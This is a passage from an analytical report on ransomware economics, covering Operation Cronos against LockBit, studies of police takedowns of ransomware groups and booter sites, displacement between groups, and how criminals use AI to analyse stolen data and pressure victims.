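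A gang needs more trust to sell a promise to delete stolen data than to sell a decryption key, because the victim can test the key but can judge the promise only by the gang's record. The firms that negotiate for victims remember that record. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security firm ESET, notes that a negotiator who has heard of a group withholding keys or keeping data may advise the victim not to pay.

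Affiliates have to trust the core group too. In most ransomware programmes the victim pays the core group, which passes on the affiliate's share. According to Krebs on Security, the American company Change Healthcare apparently paid the BlackCat group $22 million in March 2024, and an affiliate then complained that BlackCat had kept all of it. The affiliate also claimed to still hold the data that the company had reportedly paid to have destroyed. BlackCat shut down soon afterwards.

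LockBit's affiliates, by contrast, collected the ransoms themselves and sent 20% to the core group. The administrator kept control by being the only person who could supply the decryption tool, and had to join the chat with each paying victim to hand it over.

An AI model can write new malware and a new leak site in an afternoon, but it cannot produce a history of kept promises, because that history depends on what negotiators, past victims and other criminals remember.

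### How Operation Cronos attacked LockBit's name

Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation, says it got inside LockBit's systems and copied the data, took control, and locked the criminals out. Investigators obtained the source code and information on 194 affiliates. An affiliate who learns this has to assume that the police know about past attacks, and may wonder whether the police are running the next control panel.

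The police then used LockBit's leak site to publish material about the group. Some findings would worry victims. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) reports that some decryption tools failed after victims had paid, and that the group did not routinely delete stolen data. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed on and built another 127 attacks. Other findings were aimed at recruits. As many as 114 of the 194 affiliates had paid thousands to join and apparently never received a ransom.

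By May 2024 the police also held more than 2,500 decryption keys, which gave some victims an alternative to buying one from LockBit.

That month the authorities also named LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had once offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. The United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest, and Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him. The sanctions may have reduced ransom payments without changing anyone's opinion of LockBit, because a company that pays a sanctioned person risks breaking the law. The agency also mocked him by revealing that he drove an old Mercedes, not the Lamborghini he claimed. Such ridicule makes it embarrassing to work for him, though nobody has measured its effect separately.

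### What happened to LockBit afterwards

LockBit repaired its technology within days of the February 2024 takedown. Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, collected data from the group's leak site every six hours for 532 days, from June 2023 to December 2024, and recorded 1,856 victims. The site went down on 19 February and was back on 24 February. By August it had 20 mirror addresses, up from nine before the takedown.

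The supply of new victims did not recover in the same way. LockBit posted a burst of listings in May, but many were old victims it had put back on the site. SecurityWeek reports that some experts suspected the burst was a smokescreen, and that the group's claimed attacks fell sharply over the summer. In June LockBit claimed to have hacked the US Federal Reserve, but the data it published came from a much smaller financial company. After police arrested four more people on 1 October, new listings dropped again and kept falling until the monitoring ended.

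Pa Pa and colleagues also looked at victims whose entries disappeared from the site before their deadline, which may mean the victims paid. Before the takedown, many entries disappeared more than ten days early. Afterwards, almost all removals came in the last five days before the deadline. The researchers take this as a sign that victims doubted the threats and waited longer, but they cannot confirm any payment, and LockBit may have removed some entries for its own reasons.

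The second study uses LockBit's own records. In December 2024 the group launched LockBit 4.0 with a new control panel for affiliates, and in May 2025 an unknown hacker published the panel's database, which covered a little over four months. In *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, Gray, Manatova and colleagues checked the records against the blockchain, police disclosures and the leak site, then followed each attack from the creation of a copy of the ransomware to the payment.

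Affiliates had created 1,183 copies, and the researchers counted 156 of these as successful compromises. They confirmed 118 victim organisations, of which 81 negotiated and 18 paid. The payment rate was therefore 11.5% of compromises. Gray and colleagues put LockBit 3.0's rate at 54%, using figures published by the British police.

LockBit 4.0's victims paid about $2.46 million in total, of which one paid $2.1 million. The other 17 payments averaged about $21,000, and 65 of the 75 registered users received nothing.

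### What the two payment rates would do to profits

Suppose the hypothetical ransomware crew from earlier joins LockBit as an affiliate. LockBit's core group takes 20% of each $200,000 ransom, leaving the crew $160,000. Laundering costs 20% of that, leaving $128,000.

| Invented crew | Monthly result if 54% of victims pay | Monthly result if 11.5% pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI: 8 attacks at $20,000 each | $393,000 profit | $42,000 loss |
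| With AI doing the hacking: 12 attacks at $8,000 each | $733,000 profit | $81,000 profit |

A collapse in payments on this scale would have put the crew out of business before it had AI. With AI, it loses almost 90% of its profit but can carry on, so a ruined reputation does less damage than it used to. Ransom size matters just as much. If the crew collected $21,000 from each payer, the average for most of LockBit 4.0's successful affiliates, an attack would bring in about $1,500 and the crew would lose money with or without AI.

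### Why the comparison is weaker than it looks

The 54% figure is a share of affiliates, not of compromises. The National Crime Agency found that 148 affiliates had built attacks and that 80 of them had apparently received at least one ransom. Those 148 affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks, and the agency has not said how many led to payment. In the leaked database, 10 of the 54 affiliates who built an attack were paid, or 18.5%. By this measure, the share fell about threefold, rather than nearly fivefold as Gray and colleagues report.

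Even a threefold drop may be an overestimate, because the police data covers about 20 months, and an affiliate is more likely to be paid at least once in 20 months than in four. If all the earlier affiliates had worked throughout and had a steady chance of being paid, 54% over 20 months would equal about 15% over four, which is lower than LockBit 4.0's figure. The true four-month rate was probably higher because many affiliates must have joined partway through, but this measure cannot show how far individual affiliates' success fell.

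The number of victims is firmer evidence of decline. At least 2,110 victims negotiated with LockBit in the 20 months before the takedown, or about 105 a month. In the leaked database, 81 did so in a little over four months, or about 19 a month, a fall of roughly 80%. In May 2024 the police reported a similar fall, of 73%, in LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain, and Chainalysis, cited by Castaño and colleagues, estimated that the group's revenue fell by almost 80%.

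However, the database may not cover all of LockBit. LockBit's administrator said that the hacker had reached only a "lite panel". He had an obvious reason to play down the leak, but the records partly support him. Castaño and colleagues describe the panel as part of a low-tier programme, with a $777 entry fee, that LockBit used to find new recruits. Of the panel's 75 users, 62 were labelled "newbie", so experienced affiliates may have worked elsewhere. Researchers also disagree about how many ransom payments the database contains. Smeets counted eight, while Gray and colleagues found 18.

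LockBit already had problems before the police acted. Someone had leaked its ransomware-building software in September 2022, so outsiders could use it without paying the group. Criminal forums had banned its administrator, which Trend Micro says made it harder for him to reassure affiliates after the takedown. Victims of every group were also becoming less willing to pay. LockBit 4.0's payment rate of 11.5% is not far below the 14% that S-RM found among its own clients in 2024. Operation Cronos probably caused much of LockBit's decline, because new listings fell so soon afterward, but these studies cannot show how much.

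### Does paying keep a company out of the news?

Smeets used the police data to test another of the gangs' claims, that a company can avoid bad publicity by paying. He compared 100 companies that had paid LockBit with 100 that had refused, and told Computer Weekly that those that paid were more likely to get press coverage. He compares this to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

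Paying may not have caused the press coverage. A company whose systems are down for two weeks is more likely both to pay and to make the news, and large, well-known companies may be over-represented among the payers. Smeets presents the result as an initial finding and wants to test it further. Still, it is evidence against the idea that paying a ransom reliably keeps an attack private.

A WeLiveSecurity writer who heard Smeets present the work in December 2025 disagrees with him in some cases, because some companies that refused to pay faced costs several times higher than those that paid. That is a reason to pay for a decryption key that works, but not for a promise to delete data.

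### Leaders beyond reach and affiliates who move on

Khoroshev lives in Russia, where Western police cannot arrest him, and he launched a new version of LockBit seven months after they named him. Russia does sometimes act against its own cybercriminals, as the house arrest of the bulletproof host yalishanda showed, but foreign police cannot control when it does. Police can publish a gang's broken promises without Russia's help, which is one reason Operation Cronos relied on this tactic.

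Affiliates can take their skills to other gangs. The agency counted 69 active LockBit affiliates in May 2024, down from 194, and some of the others may have changed gangs. Movement between groups also helped LockBit. In a leaked chat quoted in Security Blue Team's *Understanding the LockBit Ransomware Breach*, an affiliate tells a victim that they moved to LockBit when their previous group, RansomHub, closed. At least seven of the 75 users on the new panel seem to have been LockBit affiliates before the takedown. Meurs's team, which compared several types of police intervention, found only limited displacement, but one brand's decline is weak evidence of where its former affiliates went.

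A third objection is that many extortionists have no reputation to damage. A new group can still offer to unlock two files to prove that it can decrypt the rest. Its promise to delete stolen data should be less credible than an established gang's, but a frightened company may pay anyway, as some law firms paid Silent Ransom. AI also makes it easier for one person to carry out attacks without joining a well-known programme.

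### KillSec and the arrests of 2026

The KillSec case shows that police can take over a ransomware group's site and arrest suspects when they live within reach. On 30 September 2026, police took control of KillSec's leak site and secured at least 110 terabytes of data, according to the official account carried in Albanian Daily News' *Teenager Suspected of Leading KillSec Ransomware Group* (2026). They arrested three people and searched eight properties in Greece, Romania, Spain and Britain. The suspected main operator is 16. *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (Reddick, 2026) reports that Spanish police arrested him in Alicante and that another suspect, believed to be a developer, had turned 18 in August.

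The group had appeared in 2024 and launched about 1,000 attacks. Investigators have so far identified around 500 of them as successful. It broke in mainly through software flaws and badly secured cloud storage, then threatened to publish the data it had copied. It also sold its tools cheaply as ransomware-as-a-service, so people with little skill could use them.

Police arrested the suspected leader and seized the stolen data on the same day, which is about as much as a police operation can achieve, provided nobody kept copies. But the investigation began in early 2025 and took more than a year and a half. If a teenager can build a group responsible for hundreds of successful attacks, others presumably can too, and AI makes the technical part even easier. Police will struggle to keep up if each group takes that long to catch.

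Authorities are acting often. Virtual Routes, a research organisation that tracks countermeasures against ransomware, recorded 20 developments from July to September 2026 in *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026). But punishments can be mild. The Record reported that in September an operator of the older Ryuk ransomware received a two-year sentence after extorting $1.2 million.

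Infiltration can also prevent attacks directly. When police arrested the leaders of 8Base, a group that used the Phobos ransomware, they were able to warn more than 400 companies of ongoing or imminent attacks, according to The Brussels Times' *Cybercrime leaders arrested in international ransomware crackdown*. Those warnings helped even if 8Base's affiliates later joined another group.

### Is a reputation a chokepoint?

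Criminals who sell a working decryption key need little reputation, so damaging gangs' names should do the most harm to extortion over stolen data. Backups do the least to prevent that form of the crime.

Operation Cronos was worth the effort partly because LockBit dominated a ransomware market with few groups. There are now more active groups and a record number of victims, so the same operation against any one group would affect a smaller share of attacks.

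A criminal group's reputation takes longer to rebuild than its website. LockBit had its site back in five days, but ten months later it was letting beginners join for $777. Its affiliates could resume work much faster, since they needed only an invitation from another group. The damage therefore fell mainly on Khoroshev and the LockBit brand, and much less on the affiliates who carried out the attacks.

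Police can damage a criminal group's reputation from any country, but they must first get inside the group, and that access is scarce. Once they have the group's files, they can publish what they find without an extradition treaty, and the group cannot take the evidence back.

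## Whether disruption reduces crime or moves it

Some of LockBit's affiliates may have joined other groups after Operation Cronos. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), a security firm's quarterly survey, describes a common pattern in which police disrupt a group, its affiliates scatter, and the groups that escaped absorb them and grow. If so, takedowns change which groups carry out attacks but do little to reduce the total. Others argue that criminals lose time and customers each time they are forced to move, so repeated disruption makes some of them quit and reduces total crime. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about police action against attack-for-hire websites, argues for pushing criminals back "wave after wave".

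Both sides accept that some crime moves but disagree about how much. Suppose police shut down a group that would have attacked 100 companies over the next six months, and its former members attack 40 extra companies through other groups. Displacement has cancelled 40% of the benefit, but 60 fewer companies are attacked. The pessimists are right only if displacement cancels nearly all of the benefit.

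Moving can also set criminals back. Meurs and colleagues cite research on 220 sellers who moved to another darknet market after a takedown. Most started under new identities and had to rebuild their reputations.

### Seventeen operations against ransomware groups

Meurs and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure how police action affects ransomware. They studied 12,250 victims that 134 groups named on leak sites between December 2019 and March 2024. They searched security blogs, sanctions lists and other records for action against those groups, and found 29 interventions of five types, some of them in combination.

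In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had already closed or changed its name before anyone acted. Of the 17 interventions that hit active groups, eight left the group in business, seven preceded its closure and two preceded a rebranding. (The study speaks of 17 groups, but Cl0p and LockBit each count twice among the eight because each faced two actions.)

| Type of action | Came too late | Group continued | Group stopped | Group rebranded |
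|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Freezing cryptocurrency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Free decryption tool | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Taking down the leak site | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Leak site takedown plus arrests, a decryption tool or both | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Taking down the leak site, alone or with other measures, had the best record. The group stopped after five of those eight interventions, compared with two of the nine others. Yet nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts whom the researchers interviewed expected such takedowns to be merely symbolic. Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small actions over a single large one, and varying the type of action so that groups cannot adapt.

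The evidence for this advice is weak. Meurs and colleagues tested whether the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero, which makes sense only if groups never close on their own, but groups often do. Their paper cites a Chainalysis estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted 70 days in 2022. Check Point Research found that 14 groups active in late 2025, about a fifth of the total, had disappeared by the next quarter.

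The seven stops also reduce to four groups: Egregor, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive. By the study's own dates, all five sanctions came after the sanctioned group's last listed victim, so the one group counted as stopping after sanctions had already stopped. The study counts Egregor twice, for arrests and for a takedown six days later. It counts DarkSide as stopped but also lists it as returning under the name BlackMatter, and it is unclear whether police took DarkSide's site down.

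Most groups that carried on had fewer victims afterwards, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The periods before and after were also unequal in length. LockBit had listed 1,574 victims before the February 2024 takedown and 19 after it, but the data ended 13 days after the takedown. Its daily rate fell by about 46%, from about 2.7 victims since the previous June to about 1.5, compared with a 99% fall in the totals. Its site was offline for some of those 13 days.

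Police were more likely to act against groups with more victims, especially when those victims were large companies, so the results may not apply to the many small groups now operating.

For displacement, the most important limitation is that the study tracked groups by name. If every affiliate of a closed group had joined a rival the next day, the study would still have recorded the group as stopped. Its finding of "limited" displacement means that few groups rebranded, and does not show whether total crime fell. The study also did not compare many small operations with a few large ones, and Meurs and colleagues call for more controlled research.

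### What leak sites leave out

Leak sites mostly name victims who refused to pay, so they can make a successful police operation look like a failure. If police convince victims that a group breaks its promises, more victims refuse to pay and more names appear on the site.

Claimed attacks grew by 50% in 2025, but actual attacks could have fallen. Computing reports that Chainalysis's payment rate dropped from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025. If groups named every victim who refused to pay and nobody who paid, they would have named 36.2% of victims in 2024 and 71.2% in 2025. By this rough calculation, 50% more names would mean 24% fewer attacks.

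S-RM's figures for its own clients give the opposite result. The share of its clients that paid rose from 14% to 24%, so the share of victims named would have fallen from 86% to 76%, and attacks would have risen by 70%. Neither result is reliable, because Chainalysis may use leak-site counts to work out its payment rate and S-RM sees only the companies that hire it. But the same 50% rise in names is compatible with either a substantial fall in attacks or a rise of more than 50%.

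Reports from banks have a different bias, since they presumably catch mostly victims who pay. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, counted 1,512 ransomware incidents in such reports for 2023 and 1,476 for 2024. Its three-year total implies about 1,206 for 2022, so reported incidents grew by about a quarter in 2023 and then fell by 2%. The growth stopped in 2024, the year that BlackCat closed and police disrupted LockBit. That fits the view that disruption reduces crime, but the count would also have stopped growing if fewer victims had paid.

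### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

Researchers have measured displacement better for booters, websites that knock a target offline for a fee. Booter attacks leave traces on the network, so researchers can count them without relying on what criminals choose to publish. Many of the attacks use reflectors, which are third-party servers that attackers can exploit to send large amounts of data to a victim.

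On 19 December 2018 the FBI seized 15 booter domains. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in traffic records from two internet providers and a major internet exchange, where networks connect to each other. They first bought attacks on their own servers to learn what booter traffic looked like. Then, in a 122-day series, they compared traffic in the 30 days before and after the seizure, and in the 40 days before and after.

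After the seizure, traffic going to reflectors fell sharply, and for one type the exchange saw only 22.5% of the earlier daily volume. But neither the traffic from reflectors to victims nor the number of systems under attack fell significantly. Kopp and colleagues conclude that seizing websites leaves the reflectors available for other attackers. One booter's spare domain was among the million most popular websites three days after the seizure.

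In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues found that attacks ran about 32% below the expected level for ten weeks after the same seizure. They counted attacks using decoy servers that posed as reflectors, and modelled almost three years of weekly totals to allow for growth and the time of year. Booters' self-reported totals dropped at the same time. They suggest that Kopp's team found a smaller effect because four months of data are too few to account for the season.

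Four years later, in December 2022, police carried out a larger operation, seizing 49 domains that belonged to 48 booters, about half of those operating. They seized 13 more domains in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four sets of attack data, visits to the seized domains, and chats on forums and Telegram.

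| Action | Measured by | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | Collier and colleagues | Down 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | Collier and colleagues | Down 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | Collier and colleagues | Down 32% | 10 weeks |
| The same seizure | Kopp and colleagues | No significant fall in attacks on victims | None found |
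| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | Vu and colleagues | Down 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | Vu and colleagues | No significant fall | None found |

The 2022 operation hurt the people running booters. Of the 48 booters seized, 23 never returned. The others came back in a median of 19 hours, but their new domains attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Forum users also became more worried about arrest. Yet attacks recovered within weeks, largely because new, smaller booters appeared. All 11 booters that police targeted in May 2023 came back, and nine of them had also been seized in 2022.

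Even the successful operations prevented only a small share of a year's attacks. A 32% fall lasting ten weeks prevents just over three weeks' worth of attacks, or about 6% of the annual total. If each operation cut attacks by 30% for six weeks, police would need eight or nine a year to maintain that reduction. The May 2023 seizure came less than five months after the first and had no measurable effect on attacks, which weakens the case for frequent small actions. However, it was much smaller than the first and mostly hit operators who had already shown that they would rebuild. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, or that more waves are needed.

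### How to tell a fall from a move

Measuring a takedown's effect requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without it. Much of the disagreement about the 2018 seizure may come from the choice of baseline. Collier and colleagues describe booter attacks as rising over Christmas, so a flat count in December would be a fall relative to the baseline. But Vu and colleagues found that attacks dropped significantly around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, in two of their four datasets. They accept that the season may explain part of the fall in 2022.

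A comparison group can help separate the effect of an intervention from other changes in the market. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought search adverts aimed at young people in Britain who looked for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts told them that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. British and American users share many online communities, so other changes in the market would probably have affected both countries. Attacks on British targets began to grow again after August.

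Comparing groups that police hit with groups they leave alone is harder for ransomware because affiliates can move between them. If ten attacks a month shift from a closed group to its rival, the difference between the two changes by 20 attacks a month although the total stays the same. It would be better to compare countries or kinds of crime that criminals cannot easily move between. France may be an example. The 2018 booter seizure had no significant effect there, perhaps because France has a large French-language booter market of its own.

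Studies also need to cover a long enough period. One that ended a month after the December 2022 seizures would have missed the recovery. LockBit looked close to finished at the end of 2024, but Check Point Research ranked it fourth in the first quarter of 2026, with 163 claimed victims. Only about 21% of them were American, compared with more than half in the past. The group may be avoiding the countries that pursued it hardest, or it may have recruited affiliates from elsewhere. Either way, American data alone would make some of that shift look like a fall in crime.

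More than one source is necessary because each has gaps. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports 2,627 claimed attacks for the third quarter of 2026, while *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports almost 3,000. A third leak-site tracker would have the same bias as the others. Bank reports, blockchain payments and the case files of incident response firms would be more useful, because they miss different victims than leak sites do.

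### More groups and more claimed victims

The totals for 2025 and 2026 appear to weaken the case for disruption. Police acted often, yet groups claimed more victims than ever. The market also split into more groups, though not steadily.

| Quarter | Active groups | Share of victims claimed by the ten largest | Claimed victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 51 | 68% | 977 |
| Third, 2025 | 85 | 57% | About 1,600 |
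| First, 2026 | 71 | 71% | 2,122 |
| Third, 2026 | Not comparable | Under half | A record |

The figures come from Check Point, whose results for the latest quarter Davison (2026) reports in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*. Other firms count groups differently. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports 146 active groups by June 2026 and 61 new ones in the year to March. Fragmentation also shows up outside leak sites. S-RM dealt with 67 groups in its cases in 2025, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026).

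The number of ransomware victims can rise while the number of groups falls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups* reports that leak sites named 50% more organisations in the last quarter of 2025 than in the previous one, although fewer groups were active.

Some of the scattering had causes other than police action. RansomHub, then the largest group, closed suddenly in April 2025 for reasons that remain unclear. The Gentlemen, one of the fastest-growing groups of 2026, began after a dispute between another group, Qilin, and one of its affiliates over an unpaid commission of about $48,000. Check Point Research found that 47 of the 85 leak sites active in the third quarter of 2025 listed fewer than ten victims each, and took this as a sign that affiliates were starting to work on their own.

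RansomHub's closure gives a rough idea of how much crime can move when a large ransomware group closes. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* for the second quarter of 2025 reports that RansomHub's affiliates had been adding about 75 victims a month, and that Qilin's monthly count then rose from about 35 to almost 70. If all of Qilin's growth came from RansomHub, it would account for a little under half of the lost activity. The share that moved could be higher, since affiliates may also have joined other groups. But Black Kite's *Threat Actors Surge* (2026) notes that the timing does not prove that one group replaced the other, so the share could also be lower.

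Rising totals also do not mean that takedowns fail. If AI and other causes would have increased attacks by 50%, and police action held the increase to 30%, there would be about 13% fewer attacks than without it, even though the total rose. Nobody has a good estimate of how many ransomware attacks there would have been without takedowns.

Scattering criminals into smaller groups can also change the harm to each victim. Short-lived groups have less reputation to protect than large ransomware brands, so they have less reason to supply decryption tools that work. A bug in the ransomware used by one small group, Obscura, permanently destroys files larger than a gigabyte, even if the victim pays. This may lead more victims to refuse to pay, but companies without backups still lose their data.

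### Would AI shorten the recovery?

None of these studies measured whether AI helps criminals recover from a takedown, but they suggest where it could. AI can save little time in rebuilding a website, which was already quick. After the first wave of seizures, booters took a median of eight hours to get a newly registered domain working, and the nine that police targeted twice took about one hour the second time. Winning customers back was much harder, and most of the returning booters never did.

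AI could have a larger effect on who stays in business. Some of the 23 booters that never returned probably stayed closed because their owners found starting again too much trouble, and more such owners may carry on if AI agents do the dull work. AI also reduces the skill newcomers need to build a replacement, and newcomers drove much of the recovery in 2023. The market as a whole should therefore recover faster, even if the old brands do not.

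That prediction is hard to test with the takedowns so far. The infostealers Lumma and StealC both came back within months of police action, but without knowing how quickly StealC's infections recovered, we can't tell whether it did better or worse than Lumma had a year earlier.

Booters would provide a clearer test. Police often act against them shortly before Christmas, and researchers measured both the 2018 and 2022 operations with the same network of decoy servers. They could compare the results of a similar operation now with the 19-hour median return and six-week recovery of 2022. Faster recovery alone would not show that AI was responsible, because operators also get better with practice. Seized servers and chat logs could show which operators had used AI agents to rebuild, and researchers could then compare them with operators who had not.

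For ransomware and infostealers, the most useful data would be daily counts of infections, working servers and new victims, starting months before each takedown. Payment records would show whether the criminals' income had recovered too. Police could help by sharing how many affiliates they identified and how many of those later turned up in other groups.

Some of this evidence is becoming harder to collect. Initial access brokers moved their sales off public forums during 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums*). Anyone who counted only public offers would conclude that the trade was shrinking, even though extortion claims reached a record that year.

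## Whether AI will cheapen the later stages too

The case for acting on payments, laundering and reputations assumes that those parts of a crime stay slow and expensive while AI makes hacking cheap. If AI speeds them up as well, the later chokepoints will be easier to get through. The usual argument that they will hold has three premises:

1. Negotiating, sorting stolen data, running the business and laundering are scarce because they need human labour and trust.
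2. AI can replace much of the labour.
3. AI cannot supply the trust, a legal identity or a bank account.

If all three are true, AI will make the later stages cheaper, but attackers will still have to pay for the things it cannot supply. How much protection that leaves depends on whether labour was ever the main constraint and whether criminals can get trust and identity some other way.

### Was labour the constraint?

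Reviewing stolen data is the clearest example of work that criminals leave undone. In their RUSI commentary, Lyne and MacColl describe crews that copy whole databases with automated scripts, then lack the staff, the knowledge and often the English to find the valuable material among huge quantities of junk.

MacColl offers another reason in The Record's *New criminal service plans to monetize data stolen by ransomware gangs*. Crews attack many victims, and a crew that succeeds 20% of the time can still make tens of millions of dollars, so studying each haul in depth is not worth the trouble. On that account, crews could hire people to read the data but have no reason to. AI could still change their behaviour by making a dataset so cheap to read that even a small gain justifies reading it.

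The ransomware group Akira's record is evidence against the idea that the later stages are what limits criminals' income. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) counts 78 payments to Akira in the first half of 2025, worth over $42 million. Akira had broken into hundreds of networks through SonicWall devices, which companies use for remote access. In the first half of 2026, without a campaign of that kind, it collected 39 payments worth $8.7 million. GuidePoint concludes that access determines payment volume in the short term.

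By contrast, Cl0p's MOVEit campaign had a vast number of victims, but few paid. This may be because Cl0p only copied files, while many of Akira's victims could not recover without paying. Better hacking can therefore raise attackers' income without better negotiating, if it does enough damage.

### An analyst for stolen data

FulcrumSec, a data extortion group that appeared in autumn 2025, has gone furthest in using AI after the theft. It gets into companies' cloud storage with exposed or stolen credentials and copies the data without encrypting it. In one negotiation, it explained to a victim that held loan records, step by step, how to join the separate databases into a full profile of any customer, including bank details, credit score and notes about personal difficulties.

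GuidePoint Security infers that an AI model did this analysis, because the databases were too complicated for an outsider to untangle in the time available and the work was beyond what FulcrumSec had shown before. Ransomware crews commonly set their demands by looking up a company's revenue in a business directory, whereas FulcrumSec could justify its demand by the data it had stolen.

Part of this inference is weak, because GuidePoint treats the group's clear English as a sign of AI but also suggests that its British spellings may mean it has English-speaking members. The group's own statements are more direct evidence of AI use. Uren recounts that FulcrumSec claimed to have paid for a ChatGPT summary of files from the technology company Avnet with an OpenAI key stolen from Avnet. The group also said that a team of AI agents had analysed private AI models taken from the Danish drugmaker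 Novo Nordisk. Extortionists gain from looking formidable, so these claims may be exaggerated.

Novo Nordisk was the group's most prominent target. FulcrumSec said it had spent more than two months in the company's networks and copied over a terabyte of data, according to The Straits Times' *Novo Nordisk hack claims $32m extortion attempt* (2026). The group demanded US$25 million (the headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars). It claimed that the stolen research could save a competitor three to five years. It also called the company's security "absolutely catastrophic", which Uren reads as an attempt to interest class-action lawyers.

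Novo Nordisk refused to pay, though AI may have made the threat more specific. FulcrumSec then published 264 gigabytes of data, as ACS's *Ozempic maker Novo Nordisk hit with US$25m ransom* reports, and said it was exploring private sales of some of the rest. One refusal by a very large company is weak evidence of how smaller ones would respond, and Uren notes that FulcrumSec sometimes gets paid. The group was still active in late August, when it claimed to have stolen data from the operator of Manchester and Stansted airports (ThaiCERT's *FulcrumSec Claims Theft of Manchester Airports Group Data* (2026)).

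### Lawyers who probably do not exist

DragonForce, an established ransomware-as-a-service group, seems to use AI to put legal pressure on victims. It has claimed, both during negotiations and in adverts for affiliates, to have lawyers on its staff. A victim may then fear that the criminals know exactly which breaches it must report and who could sue it. GuidePoint thinks the claim is almost certainly false and that the "lawyer" is an AI model, whose advice only has to sound plausible.

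DragonForce also sells this kind of help to its partners. In August 2025 it launched a "data analysis service" that produces scripts for extortion calls, draft letters to managers and pseudo-legal advice, according to Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight*. Lyne and MacColl thought analysing stolen data might become a specialised criminal service, and DragonForce's looks like an early version. If many crews came to depend on one such service, police could try to take it down, but the crews could easily switch to a general-purpose AI model.

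In both cases AI gave criminals things they used to lack, namely fluent English, the patience to work through databases and some knowledge of the law. This probably affects mainly victims without advisers. A small firm negotiating alone may believe a false legal threat that a breach lawyer could dismiss within an hour.

### Hack more victims, or press each one harder?

Uren sees two responses to falling payment rates. The crews linked to INC and Lynx, whose FortiBleed campaign collected far more access than they used, break into more companies to make up for fewer payments. FulcrumSec tries to get more from each victim.

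Qilin, the group that claimed the most victims in early 2026, shows how badly the pursuit of volume can go, whether or not AI was behind it.

| Qilin | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims claimed on its leak site | 326 | 659 |
| Payments identified | 65 | 43 |
| Average payment | $413,000 | $463,000 |
| Total received | $26.8 million | $19.9 million |
| Received per claimed victim | $82,000 | $30,000 |

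The first four rows come from GuidePoint, and the last divides the total by the number of claimed victims. Because leak sites are biased, this ratio is not a payment rate. Investigators identify some payments months after they are made, so the 2026 total will probably rise, but they would have to find about 88 more payments to restore the 2025 ratio. GuidePoint suspects that many of Qilin's attacks no longer do enough damage to make victims pay, because victims now tend to pay only when they have lost their backups. Qilin may also have lost experienced affiliates to rivals.

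With AI doing its hacking and only 15% of victims paying, the invented ransomware crew makes $192,000 a month, half of what it made when 25% paid. To make up the difference, it could attack 24 networks a month instead of 12, or raise its average ransom from $200,000 to about $333,000. Attacking more networks works only if the crew can also negotiate with more victims, and its limit was 12 a month.

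Suppose AI also takes over the negotiating, at no cost and without limit. The crew can now carry out 40 attacks a month, the most its servers allow, and makes a profit of $800,000 even though only 15% of victims pay. Seizing half its servers would now halve that profit, whereas before it would have achieved nothing. Automating negotiation would therefore make payment controls less effective and action against hosting more effective, at least until the crew rented new servers. The crew would also have to launder $1.2 million a month instead of $360,000. All of this assumes that victims pay as readily when they negotiate with a machine.

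### Selling what the victim would not buy back

When a victim refuses to pay, the stolen files usually earn nothing. *Leak Bazaar* (Harper, 2026) analyses a March 2026 advert on a Russian-language forum for a marketplace of the same name, which would sell such files. The operator promised software that would strip out junk, read documents and turn database exports into spreadsheets, with human analysts checking the results. The marketplace would group the material by likely buyer, for example offering unpublished financial results to traders and research to competitors.

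Suppliers would keep 70% of each sale. They could sell a dataset once at full price or repeatedly at half price, so three buyers would bring in 1.5 times as much as an exclusive sale. Leak Bazaar also offered to advise on ransom negotiations, using the sorted data as leverage.

The Leak Bazaar marketplace seems to have stalled. *Leakbazaar*, a page on the extortion tracker Ransomware.live, lists nine victims, all of which the tracker found on 10 May 2026. It had recorded no others by mid-November, and the marketplace's site was unreachable when the tracker last checked in August. Private sales could have continued without trackers seeing them. The tracker estimates that all nine attacks took place within the four weeks before 10 May, so Leak Bazaar was apparently selling newly stolen data rather than data that crews had kept from older thefts. One listing offered the records of 167,303 patients.

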